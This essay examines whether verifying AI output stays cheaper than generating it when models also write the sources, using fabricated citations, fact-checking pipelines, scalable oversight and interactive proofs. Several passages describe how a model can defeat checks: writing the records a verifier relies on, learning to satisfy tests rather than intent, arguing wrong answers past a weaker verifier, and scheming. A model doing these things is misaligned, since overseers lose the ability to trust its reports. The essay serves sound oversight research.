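# Checking AI output against sources that AI wrote

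## Claims, checks and the sources that checks rely on

People check what an AI system writes by comparing it with something outside the system, such as a web page, a scientific paper, an entry in a citation database, a set of software tests or a formal definition. Language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, now write a growing share of that outside material, and sometimes the model being checked wrote the page that the checker consults. Confirming an answer usually takes less work than finding it, but it is an open question whether this remains true when models write both the answer and the sources.

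In December 2025, a journal that Ben Williamson helps to edit received a manuscript citing a 2021 article attributed to him, "Education governance and datafication". Williamson (2026), who studies data and governance in education, recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that he never wrote it, and that a web search turned up a second version with a different journal, a different year and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, with whom he has written other work. Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work, also had an entry for the nonexistent article, which it had built from other papers' reference lists. The librarian Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that this entry had gathered 43 citations. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, ChatGPT replied that it existed and gave as its source another journal's web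 page, which only cited the article.

Nobody has established who wrote the citation first. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which points to human error, though Tay is unsure of those dates because the outlets are so poor. Models do produce citations of this kind. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this citation, which found it to be a predictable recombination of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. In the simplest case, a model writes a sentence about schools and data and adds the citation. A checker looks the citation up and finds an entry that exists only because models wrote the same citation into earlier papers, so the citation passes the check even though the article does not exist.

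The claim here is that the article exists. The verifier is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects the claim, such as an editor or, in Tay's test, ChatGPT. Reference material is whatever the verifier compares the claim with, in this case the Google Scholar entry or the other journal's page. Reference material is a model-written source if a language model produced all or most of its text, and also a self-written source if the same model produced the claim. A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. A citation-only entry is a database record based only on other papers' citations.

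Citing a work also implies that it supports the sentence, and a real article may not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a large audit of scientific reference lists, consider this failure more common than outright fabrication and harder to detect. Checking whether a cited work exists is easier than checking whether it supports the sentence, so it is a good place to see what goes wrong.

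A source is independent of the claim it is used to check if its errors are unrelated to the claim's errors. Having many sources does not make them independent. Forty-three citations of an article would be strong evidence if 43 authors had each read it, but if they copied the reference from one another, the last 42 citations add nothing to the first. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing describes an article that somebody invented to show authors how the publisher Elsevier wanted references formatted. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science, a commercial citation index, cite the invented article.

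Models can also make the same mistakes without copying. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 1% of questions. If both are wrong on 5%, their errors are correlated, meaning they share mistakes more often than their accuracies alone would predict. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports on a preprint that traced two invented experts, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, through hundreds of AI-generated documents that people had produced independently. A reader who found Vasquez in two of them might well take the second as confirmation of the first.

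A record of provenance would settle such cases by showing who or what produced a document, when, and from which earlier sources. Reference lists seldom include one. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of references in AI survey papers, points out that readers cannot tell from a garbled reference alone whether the error came from a model, a forgetful author or a faulty reference manager.

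### How search-based fact-checking works

Automatic checkers that handle whole texts tend to follow a sequence that *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls decompose, retrieve and verify. Such a checker might be given the sentence "Ben Williamson has written with Nelli Piattoeva, and their article 'Education Governance and Datafication' came out in 2022."

The checker begins by splitting. A language model breaks the sentence into claims that can each be true or false alone. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prints the instructions it uses for this: separate the halves of a conjunction if they might get different verdicts, keep names, dates and quantities, add nothing. The example yields three claims:

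1. Williamson has written with Piattoeva.
2. Williamson and Piattoeva wrote an article called "Education Governance and Datafication".
3. That article came out in 2022.

Only the first is true. Wang and colleagues note that splitting introduces errors of its own, because models cut sentences too finely or change their meaning. Their system splits only complicated sentences.

In the next step, retrieval, the checker sends a query to a search engine and collects the results. By default, ElementCheck takes the top ten snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under each result. For the claim about the article, some of those snippets will probably come from the reference lists of papers that cite it, and a few lines out of context may not show this.

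Then a model judges each claim against the retrieved text and returns one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. *EvoTrustRAG* restricts its judge to the supplied text. This reduces the risk that the judge will rely on memory and accept a claim because it sounds familiar, but it also leaves the judge with nothing to check a bad page against. *FactCorrector* (2026) counts a claim as supported if at least one passage in the knowledge source "undebatably supports" it, and defines a text's factual precision as the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. The example should score 1/3, but it scores 3/3 if the judge accepts a line from a reference list as adequate support.

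A denial among the snippets can change the outcome. ElementCheck labels unresolved conflicts "not enough information", so Williamson's own account might be enough to block a positive verdict if the search found it. In Tay's trials, the paid version of ChatGPT sometimes found a post by the supposed authors and called the article fake, but reached a different conclusion under other prompts.

Some systems put a formula where the reading judge was. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores a claim $c$, made in answer to a question $x$, against the set $D$ of retrieved documents:

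$$R(c) = \max_{d \in D}\,[\,\mathrm{sim}(x,d)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(c,d)\,]_+$$

$\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close two texts are in meaning, using numerical representations of sentences, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. The system drops claims that score below a threshold. Because the formula takes the maximum over documents, one high-scoring page is enough to keep a claim. A page on the right topic that repeats a false claim almost word for word will score about as high as a page can.

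Searching costs money and takes time, and newer checkers are designed to search less. *EAVer* (2026) has a model mark its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low and group the claims by the person or thing they are about. If the model marks every claim in a group high, it gives its verdicts without searching. It then checks those claims against whatever it retained from its training.

### Oversight when there is nothing to look up

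Search helps with claims that somebody has already written about. It helps less with a new proof or a long program, particularly when the system that produced it is more capable than the person responsible for it. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The term also covers methods meant to solve this problem, in which a weaker overseer judges a stronger system's work. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* emphasizes methods in which AI systems supervise one another.

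The experiment in the Anthropic paper tested about the simplest method of this kind. People answered two sets of questions, an academic multiple-choice exam and a reading test under time pressure, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant did alone and better than they did unaided. They had only the assistant's replies, their own knowledge and whatever they managed to read. The experimenters also had an answer key, without which they could not have known that the method worked.

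In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. The judge's reference material is what the debaters put forward: their arguments, and any passages they quote from sources. In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer to help a judge, and the material is the answer itself together with whatever the critic holds it against, such as a document or the result of running a test. (The word "debate" has a looser use as well. In *MAD-Fact* (2025) several models with assigned roles discuss each claim over retrieved documents, which is really a more elaborate judging step in search-based fact-checking.)

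### Three ways a model's output becomes its own check

The most familiar way for AI-written text to reach a checker is publication on the web, where a later search retrieves it. This could happen with any of the papers that cite the Williamson article. Published text can also reach a checker through its training data. Zhao and colleagues warn that developers often train models on the same open-access papers in which fabricated citations now appear, so a checker that answers from memory, as EAVer does when its confidence is high, may still rely on text that AI wrote.

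Output can also enter a catalogue or database, which removes context that publication alone leaves in place. Readers can see that a line in a reference list is only a citation, but a catalogue record for a nonexistent article has the same fields as a record for a real one. Tay describes library systems that generate a page from which a reader could request such an article on interlibrary loan. Even careful auditors have to choose a cutoff for what counts as real. According to the supplement to their audit, Zhao and colleagues accept a reference if Google Scholar has a citation-only entry for it with at least three citations, a lenient rule they chose so as to underestimate the problem. The Williamson article has 43 citations, so it would count as real under this rule.

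On the remaining route, the model drafts the test, the definition or the answer key, so nothing false needs to appear in public. If a model writes both a program and its tests, a single misreading of the task can end up in both. Something similar can happen in fact-checking research. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses a language model to label each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. It uses those labels both to set the threshold for dropping claims and to measure how well the threshold works. If the model consistently mislabels some kind of claim, the error will affect the threshold and the evaluation will not reveal it. This matters for soundness, the guarantee that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a stated small probability. If that guarantee is calibrated on a model's labels, it covers only agreement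 with that model.

Checks can depend on AI output to different degrees. Wang and colleagues took claims that people had annotated and used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to match each claim to the sentence it came from in the original text. The answer key therefore depended partly on the model, but the model did not determine what was true. Two human annotators reviewed 500 of its pairings and agreed with 97.4% and 95.2% of them.

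### Producing something plausible and producing something true

"Is checking cheaper than generating?" sounds like a single question. It has different answers depending on what the generating is supposed to produce.

Generating a plausible claim takes much less work than checking it. *GhostCite* (2026) observes that academic citations follow rigid templates, which models easily imitate. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), learning to predict the next word favours fluency over accuracy, and later training on human ratings can make this worse by penalising "I don't know". Zhao and colleagues collect experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of the citations that models generated were fabricated, depending on the model and the date. To check the second version of the Williamson article, somebody has to open the volume it cites and look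 for pages 3515 to 3531. Quicker checks easily miss fabrications, since those in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* often name a real venue and have an identifier that begins with the right digits.

A true claim with a real source takes more work to produce than to check, often much more. To support a sentence about schools and data with a real article, someone has to search the literature, read some of it and find a passage that fits. A verifier who receives the citation can skip the search and go straight to the passage.

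Generating a citation and checking it can also take similar amounts of effort. Academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus retrieve papers from a curated database. Tay describes one design for such tools in which the model writes only an identifier for each paper, and ordinary code confirms that the identifier matches a retrieved document before filling in the full reference. In a test of 100 references, Tay found that tools of this type almost never fabricate one, although they still cite real papers for claims those papers do not support. Because this process already checks that the work exists, a second lookup in the same database would save no work.

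For an editor who must screen every incoming reference list, the relevant comparison is between the effort of checking and the effort of producing plausible text. A researcher deciding whether to verify one answer or redo the work needs to compare checking with producing a true answer. In both cases, the effort of checking has to include whatever it takes to reach the right verdict, because a lookup that returns a citation-only entry is as easy as any other. For the Williamson article, that means going to the journal's own pages or writing to Williamson.

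People disagree about how much that extra work changes. One view is that checking still takes less work than producing, even when models write much of the reference material. Another is that model-written sources remove the saving, because the verifier has to check the sources as well as the claim. A third is that it doesn't matter whether a model wrote the source, as long as the source's errors are unrelated to the claim's errors. The disagreement involves four questions: how far fabricated citations have entered the scholarly record, what happens to search-based fact-checking as the web fills with model-written pages, whether debate and critique can expose a bad source, and whether checks can rest on something that models did not write.

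## The case that checking stays cheaper than producing

People who argue that checking will stay easier than producing usually start with puzzles. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, while checking a finished grid is trivial. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but a visitor can quickly tell whether it works. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. No known method on existing computers can recover the primes from their product, but anyone given the primes can confirm the answer with a single multiplication.

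Complexity theory makes this intuition precise. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has supporting evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if the question is whether a number has a factor smaller than some limit, the factor is the witness. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a witness. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are far harder to solve than to check.

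The alignment researcher Jan Leike applies the idea to AI oversight in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People struggle to find subtle bugs in a large code base. But if a second language model points to a suspicious line, they can decide whether it is a bug with much less work than it would take to find it themselves. With this help, an overseer could supervise a system that writes better code than the overseer does.

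### Wentworth's counterexample and the pile of sand

John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from a biased sample of problems. In his post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP consists by definition of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P ≠ NP is therefore only a belief that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy, which is a much weaker claim than that checking is easier in general.

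He then gives a problem where checking is harder than producing. A program halts if it eventually stops. It is trivial to write one that does, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

The main reply in the comments starts with everyday examples: reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them more easily than they could write it. The commenter then replaces the halting program with a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. Anyone can meet that requirement by making a twelve-inch pile, but confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches meets it takes very precise instruments and deciding exactly what "tall" means. Making a tall pile can therefore be easier than judging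 a borderline one, but the person who ordered it doesn't have to judge it, because they can ask for a taller one. Likewise, somebody who asks for a program that halts, and gets one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, can ask for another.

According to a reply in the thread, the difficulty is that a checker has to handle every input it might receive, including inputs chosen to fool it. Asking for another attempt is little help against an adversary who is looking for a pile that seems clearly tall enough but isn't. The reply also casts doubt on the everyday examples. Reviewing is easier than writing only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem were punishable by death. People also tend to delegate tasks whose results they can check, so experience with delegation makes such tasks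 seem more common than they are.

The optimist answered that under that rule nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation only requires a "meaningful probability of being caught". The optimist conceded that checking whether arbitrary code is secure is much harder than writing secure code, since a defender has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But the optimist argued that a claim to have found a flaw is usually easy to check, and that if the reasoning is too hard to follow, the finder can demonstrate a working attack. The commenter had looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Another participant objected that fixing the flaws a model reports, one after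 another, never establishes that none remain, which is what the user wants to know.

Others objected to the word "verify". In complexity theory, it means checking a proof that comes with the answer, and nobody in the halting example supplied a proof. One commenter gave the example of a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Producing such a number is easy. Recognising one is very hard from the number alone, but easy if the two primes are supplied with it.

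I think both sides were right about something, would be the diplomatic verdict, but they were right about different claims.

Wentworth showed that no general law makes checking easier than producing. The commenter showed that whoever assigns the work can accept only answers that are easy to check. This works only if the checker can tell clear cases from unclear ones. A citation-only entry in Google Scholar looks like a clear case, so an editor who finds one has no reason to send the manuscript back. A cited article is also weaker proof than a pair of primes, because multiplying the primes confirms a factorization no matter who supplied them, while an article supports a claim only if it exists and is right.

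Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He guesses that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, believes something stronger than the slogan, that checking solutions is generally easy. If checking is generally easy, delegation would be viable in a deep and general sense. But a solution can be easier to check than to produce and still be hard to check. Refereeing a 300-page proof takes far less work than discovering it, and may still take more time than any referee has.

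*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on AI coding agents, argues that checking code has become harder than producing it. Tests and scoring rubrics only approximate what the user wants, and training a model against them makes the approximation worse, because the model learns to satisfy the test. The thread's adversary could realistically arise this way, without any intention to deceive.

### Random checks and the chance of being fooled

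In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how large a "meaningful probability of being caught" is, and how many checks it takes, when a person questions a language model. In an interactive proof, a powerful and untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who can ask questions. Here the prover is the model, which is allowed unlimited computing power and any strategy. The verifier is a person who has time for a limited number of rounds, sometimes makes mistakes and can't see inside the model.

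In each round, the person picks something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim. If it passes, the evidence for the claim grows, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold they chose in advance. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim by default.

In the paper's running example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer turns this claim into a list of requirements: each session fits the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or room overlap. In each round the organizer draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Suppose Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and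 a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organizer draws the requirement that these sessions don't overlap, the check fails whatever the model replies.

The paper defines a false-pass bound $q$, an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes one check. The evidence $M$ starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by $1/q$. An organizer who will tolerate a probability $\delta$ of accepting a false claim sets the threshold for $M$ at $1/\delta$.

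Some invented numbers show how this works. A large conference has 400 requirements, and the model's schedule breaks 40 of them. A random check has a 90% chance of landing on a requirement that holds, so the probability that 29 checks all pass is

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047,$$

which is under 5%. Each pass multiplies $M$ by about 1.11. After 28 passes $M$ is 19.1, and after 29 it is 21.2, just over the threshold of $1/0.05 = 20$. The organizer has at least a 95% chance of catching a schedule this bad, and has looked at no more than 29 of its 400 requirements.

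The soundness theorem shows that if the claim is false, the probability that the organizer ever accepts it is at most $\delta$, whatever the model does. A false claim passes a check with probability at most $q$, which turns $M$ into $M/q$, and otherwise it fails, which turns $M$ into zero. The average after the check is therefore at most $q \cdot M/q = M$. Since $M$ starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average, Ville's inequality implies that it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This remains true if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

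How much work the method saves depends on the claim. The figure of 29 assumes that a bad schedule breaks at least a tenth of its requirements, but the claim in the paper is that the schedule has no conflicts. A schedule with one conflict among 400 requirements passes each random check with probability 0.9975. Ruling that out takes 1,197 random checks, about three times as many as going through the whole list once. Zhang and colleagues have a similar case with 100 requirements, in which an organizer who carries out 90% of checks correctly needs 332 passed checks. Random checks can establish with little work that a document is mostly right, but they are a poor way to establish that it is flawless.

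Human error adds to the cost. If the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least $c$, the false-pass bound rises to

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

With $c = 0.9$, the organizer of the 400-requirement conference needs 32 passes instead of 29. Each check may go wrong one time in ten, so even if the model answers perfectly, a flawless schedule is guaranteed only a $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%, chance of acceptance. With $c = 0.995$, the organizer needs 29 passes and the guaranteed chance is 86%. The paper has no measurements of $c$ for real reviewers.

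Some tasks allow much stronger checks. To test a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers), a verifier can multiply the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones, multiply the same list by the second matrix and then the first, and compare the results. A wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2, even if only one entry is wrong, so five checks with new random lists reduce the risk to at most about 3%. For 20-by-20 matrices, five checks take 11,700 arithmetic operations, while redoing the multiplication takes 15,600. The saving grows with the size of the matrices.

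Looser questioning is less dependable. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model acted as verifier without prescribed checks or an evidence threshold. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 67% of the true initial answers from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15% of the false ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted 6%, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. But on harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the true initial answers and 32% of the false ones. This may be because Haiku lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood.

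### If the model also writes the records

So far the organizer has compared the schedule with records that came from the speakers and the venue. Suppose the model compiled those records too, and filled them in so that they agree with its schedule. Lee's train arrives at noon, but the record lists Lee as free all morning. The organizer draws requirements at random as before, and every check passes. The 40 conflicts are still there, but a false claim now passes each check with probability 1, so each pass multiplies the evidence $M$ by 1, and $M$ stays at its starting value whether the organizer runs 29 checks or 29,000.

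This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the claim as the organizer wrote it. If the claim is that the schedule fits the records, it is now true. The claim that the speakers will turn up is separate, and the checks provide no evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that checking a retrieved source does not establish whether the source is correct.

The method therefore needs records whose content doesn't depend on the prover. The paper requires records to stay fixed during the review, which prevents the model from editing them when a question comes up but doesn't help if the model wrote them before the review began. Other methods also need a fixed standard of correctness. In mathematics, a proof assistant provides one by checking formal proofs step by step. In complexity results for debate, occasional human judgments define what is correct.

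Partly contaminated records may be more dangerous, because some checks still fail and the process appears to work. Suppose the model's records hide 30 of the 40 conflicts. A random check then finds a conflict with probability 10/400, or 2.5%, so the organizer would need 119 passes to keep the risk of accepting the schedule under 5%. An organizer who didn't know about the hidden conflicts would stop at 29 passes and accept the schedule 48% of the time, while believing the risk to be under 5%.

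Optimists reasonably answer that the organizer needs independent records only for the requirements in the random sample. Calling the speakers and the venue to check 29 randomly chosen requirements restores the original bound and is still much less work than arranging the conference. An editor could check a long reference list the same way, by choosing some citations at random and looking them up in the journals themselves. The saving shrinks as each independent check takes more work, and it disappears if nobody who knows the answer can be reached.

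### SAFE and the price of a check

*Long-form factuality in large language models*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, gives the best-known cost figures for search-based fact-checking. Its checker, SAFE, followed the usual sequence of splitting, searching and judging, using Google Search. SAFE agreed with human raters' labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers found SAFE right in 76 and the raters right in 19. Checking an answer cost about 19 cents with SAFE, less than a twentieth of the four dollars it cost with human raters.

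That ratio compares two kinds of checker, not checking with producing. Checking an answer with SAFE costs more than producing one, since a language model could write a plausible answer for well under 19 cents. SAFE also makes mistakes. If the 100 disputed cases were typical, it was wrong on about 7% of all the facts (24% of the 28% in dispute), plus any on which it made the same mistake as the raters.

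Later work gives more reasons for caution, including the splitting errors that Wang and colleagues describe. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which explanations from a language model made human fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note that retrieval increasingly relies on text that language models wrote, and that a checker still has to choose among the pages it finds. A search costs the same whether the page it returns is true or false, so SAFE could keep its price advantage even if it became much less accurate.

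### Recognising a fact and recalling it

*The Future of Facts*, from May 2026, is mainly about checks that involve no search. People can often recognise a name on a list that they couldn't recall, and language models seem to have a similar advantage. This advantage is hard to study with real facts, because researchers seldom know how often a given fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore used language models to invent 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

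The researchers trained eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), on ten paraphrases of each fact. The training text contained only statements. Throughout training, they tested generation by asking what cures the disease, and verification by asking whether a given candidate, right or wrong, was the cure.

All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them, and for a time they judged candidate answers well above chance while producing almost no correct ones. Further training usually closed this gap, though it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. After continued training on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more gradually and settled at a higher level.

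Commercial models follow a similar pattern with real facts. GPT 5.4 at a low reasoning setting was right 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, and Alice is right. If they ask the model to check both scores, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. It accepts both 10% of the time and neither 17.6% of the time.

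Part of this gap arises because a random yes-or-no answer is right half the time, while a random guess at a basketball score is almost never right. The odds for Alice and Bob also assume that the model's errors on the two questions are unrelated. An earlier study by Song and colleagues found no gap on a standard set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the facts being so well covered in training that models could both recall and recognise them. Even so, a user who already has a candidate answer can often get more from a model than one who has to ask for the answer.

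The study's results are less encouraging for cheap checkers. Smaller versions of the commercial models had wider gaps, and they lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept correct ones. More reasoning made no meaningful difference to overall accuracy. Adding a second model is also a weaker safeguard than the models' individual accuracy suggests. On stock-market prices, the GPT and Gemini models each exceeded 90% accuracy, but they failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

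Updating the facts caused a further problem. The researchers rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer and trained the models again. When asked open questions, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. When asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the old and the new. None of the new sentences said the old answer was wrong, and real corrections often don't either. The commercial models showed traces of the same problem with the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the chart position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

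The invented facts also show that this kind of verification measures exposure to a claim rather than its truth. Blue Striped Axzazari is not a real disease, but the models learned to confirm its cure from repeated exposure to ten paraphrases. A model trained on enough reference lists that cite the nonexistent Williamson article could come to confirm it in the same way.

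## The case that model-written sources remove the saving

The optimists' examples work because the checker has something dependable to hold the claim against, such as the product of two primes or records that came from the speakers themselves. Pessimists answer that everyday checking mostly consists of looking things up, and that models now write much of what there is to find. Their argument has five steps:

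1. Checking a factual claim takes less work than establishing it because the checker can look it up instead of repeating the research.
2. A lookup settles the matter only if an entry would be unlikely to exist for a false claim.
3. Language models make it cheap to create entries for false claims.
4. A checker who finds an entry therefore has to examine the source behind it, and then that source's own sources, since the same doubt applies to each of them.
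5. This extra work uses up the saving.

The argument covers claims about what somebody wrote, what a trial found or what a drug does. It doesn't apply to the two primes, or to a proof that a computer checks line by line, because step 1 leaves out anything people check by calculation.

Step 2 follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{entry})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{entry})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{entry}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{entry}\mid\text{false})}$$

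Suppose, using invented figures, that an editor thinks a citation has a 50% chance of being real, and an index has entries for 95% of real articles and 1% of nonexistent ones. Finding an entry then raises the probability that the article is real to 99%. If the index later has entries for 50% of nonexistent articles, the lookup still takes a few seconds, but finding an entry raises the probability to only 66%.

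Something similar happens in the files of AI research agents, which run experiments and write papers about them. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 such papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The obvious automated check, searching the files for the reported number, accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. The files can contain thousands of results, many with the same value, so finding a number there is weak evidence of where it came from.

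For step 3, *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) points out that the expertise, labour and time needed to write a plausible paper used to work as a rough filter, and that this effort has fallen much faster than the effort needed for checking. Just a few entries can also mislead a checker. In early 2024 a team led by the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a skin condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints, whose lead author had a name that translates to "lying loser". Futurism reports that within weeks Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies.

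Step 3 is weaker for some indexes than others. Tay notes that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two open databases of academic papers, appear to show only references that they can match to a work they hold. An editor who uses them instead of Google Scholar avoids the citation-only entries. But these databases can still include a wholly AI-generated paper from a preprint server, because it is a real work, so a stricter index helps the editor check whether an article exists but not whether it is right.

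The reason to go on to the source's sources is that authors pass on claims they haven't checked. Tay cites an estimate from 2003, long before language models, that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. AI assistants add more intermediaries. In an example from *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026), an assistant credited a claim about courage and fear to a book, *Feeling & Knowing*, but it had taken the claim from a synthesis note, and the book was two hops away. Somebody who checked only that the book exists would have missed the note.

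### What tracing costs, and where the cost stops

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the work in step 4 grows. Assume that examining a source takes 10 minutes, that each source rests on three others, and that the checker follows them three levels down. The total for one claim is

$$10\times(1+3+9+27)=400\text{ minutes},$$

or six hours and 40 minutes. A fourth level would bring it to 1,210 minutes. Real papers often cite the same works as one another, which would shorten the list. The figure is also the price of accepting a claim. Rejecting one may take only ten minutes, if the first source turns out not to exist.

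The time needed for checking is limited, because the checker can give up on the references and establish the fact afresh. If that takes two hours, a checker who knows this has no reason to trace references for 400 minutes. A checker who can't tell in advance how far the references go can trace them for two hours and then start afresh, which takes four hours at most. Bad references can therefore make checking take as long as original inquiry, or at most about twice as long.

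For the pessimists, having to fall back on original inquiry is bad enough, since that is the work it takes to produce a true answer. The amount of work depends on the claim. A checker can email Williamson to find out afresh whether he wrote an article, but finding out afresh whether a drug works takes a clinical trial, and the medical literature exists so that doctors don't have to run one. Ma considers the objection that the only real way to check a scientific result is to reproduce it, and concedes that empirical reproduction needs separate treatment. The upper limit on the work of checking is highest where lookups used to save the most, and it assumes that the original evidence still exists. If the only witness to a conversation has died, the checker has only what people wrote down.

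Ma adds that every reader who wants to verify a paper has to repeat the work. If a fact takes two hours to establish, a hundred careful readers will spend two hundred hours in total unless they share the result. Many will skip the check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict the same of companies, because when AI can do a task cheaply and people can't afford to verify the result, the firm's rational choice is to use it unverified, while others carry much of the risk.

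### Citations are the easy case

Most of the evidence about contaminated sources concerns academic references, which Zhao and colleagues argue are unusually easy to check. Each reference is a discrete item, the cited work either exists or doesn't, and large databases are available to look it up. Science also has strong citation norms and several layers of review. Even so, references to nonexistent works get into preprints, and most of those that the audit followed from preprint to journal were still in the published version.

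Policy memos and clinical notes have no comparable index for the facts they state. Zhao and colleagues conclude that in government reports, legal filings, clinical documentation, corporate knowledge bases and journalism, such errors are probably more common, harder to detect and less likely to be corrected.

This is an inference, since the audit covered only scientific papers. The part about detection seems right. If an editor with several databases can't be sure of catching a nonexistent article, a civil servant with a search engine is unlikely to do better on a claim about school attendance. The part about prevalence is less certain, because it also depends on how often people in those fields use models carelessly and on who is looking for mistakes. Legal filings are an odd item on the list, because case law has excellent databases and the other side has a strong incentive to check them.

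Zhao and colleagues describe even the ground truth for citations as "well-defined for now". They found that citation-only entries have become much more common since 2024.

### When the reviewer's background reading is also AI-made

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which AI agents gradually take over research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. This research is harder to check than any citation. Each generation of agents would help to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

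The paper assumes that the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Its concern is what it calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much can be learned about one model from an experiment on another. People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to find. Their reasons concern the work under review, but they become more worrying if AI also wrote the literature from which the reviewer learned the field.

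Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, and this optimisation pressure tends to leave errors that people overlook. A reviewer might still notice such an error if it conflicts with earlier papers. But if models trained in the same way wrote those papers, their remaining errors also tend to be ones that reviewers overlook, and the conflict may never appear.

Agents also make what the paper calls alien mistakes, which don't resemble human ones. Its example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. A reviewer who has read many AI-made papers that name files this way has even less reason to find it strange.

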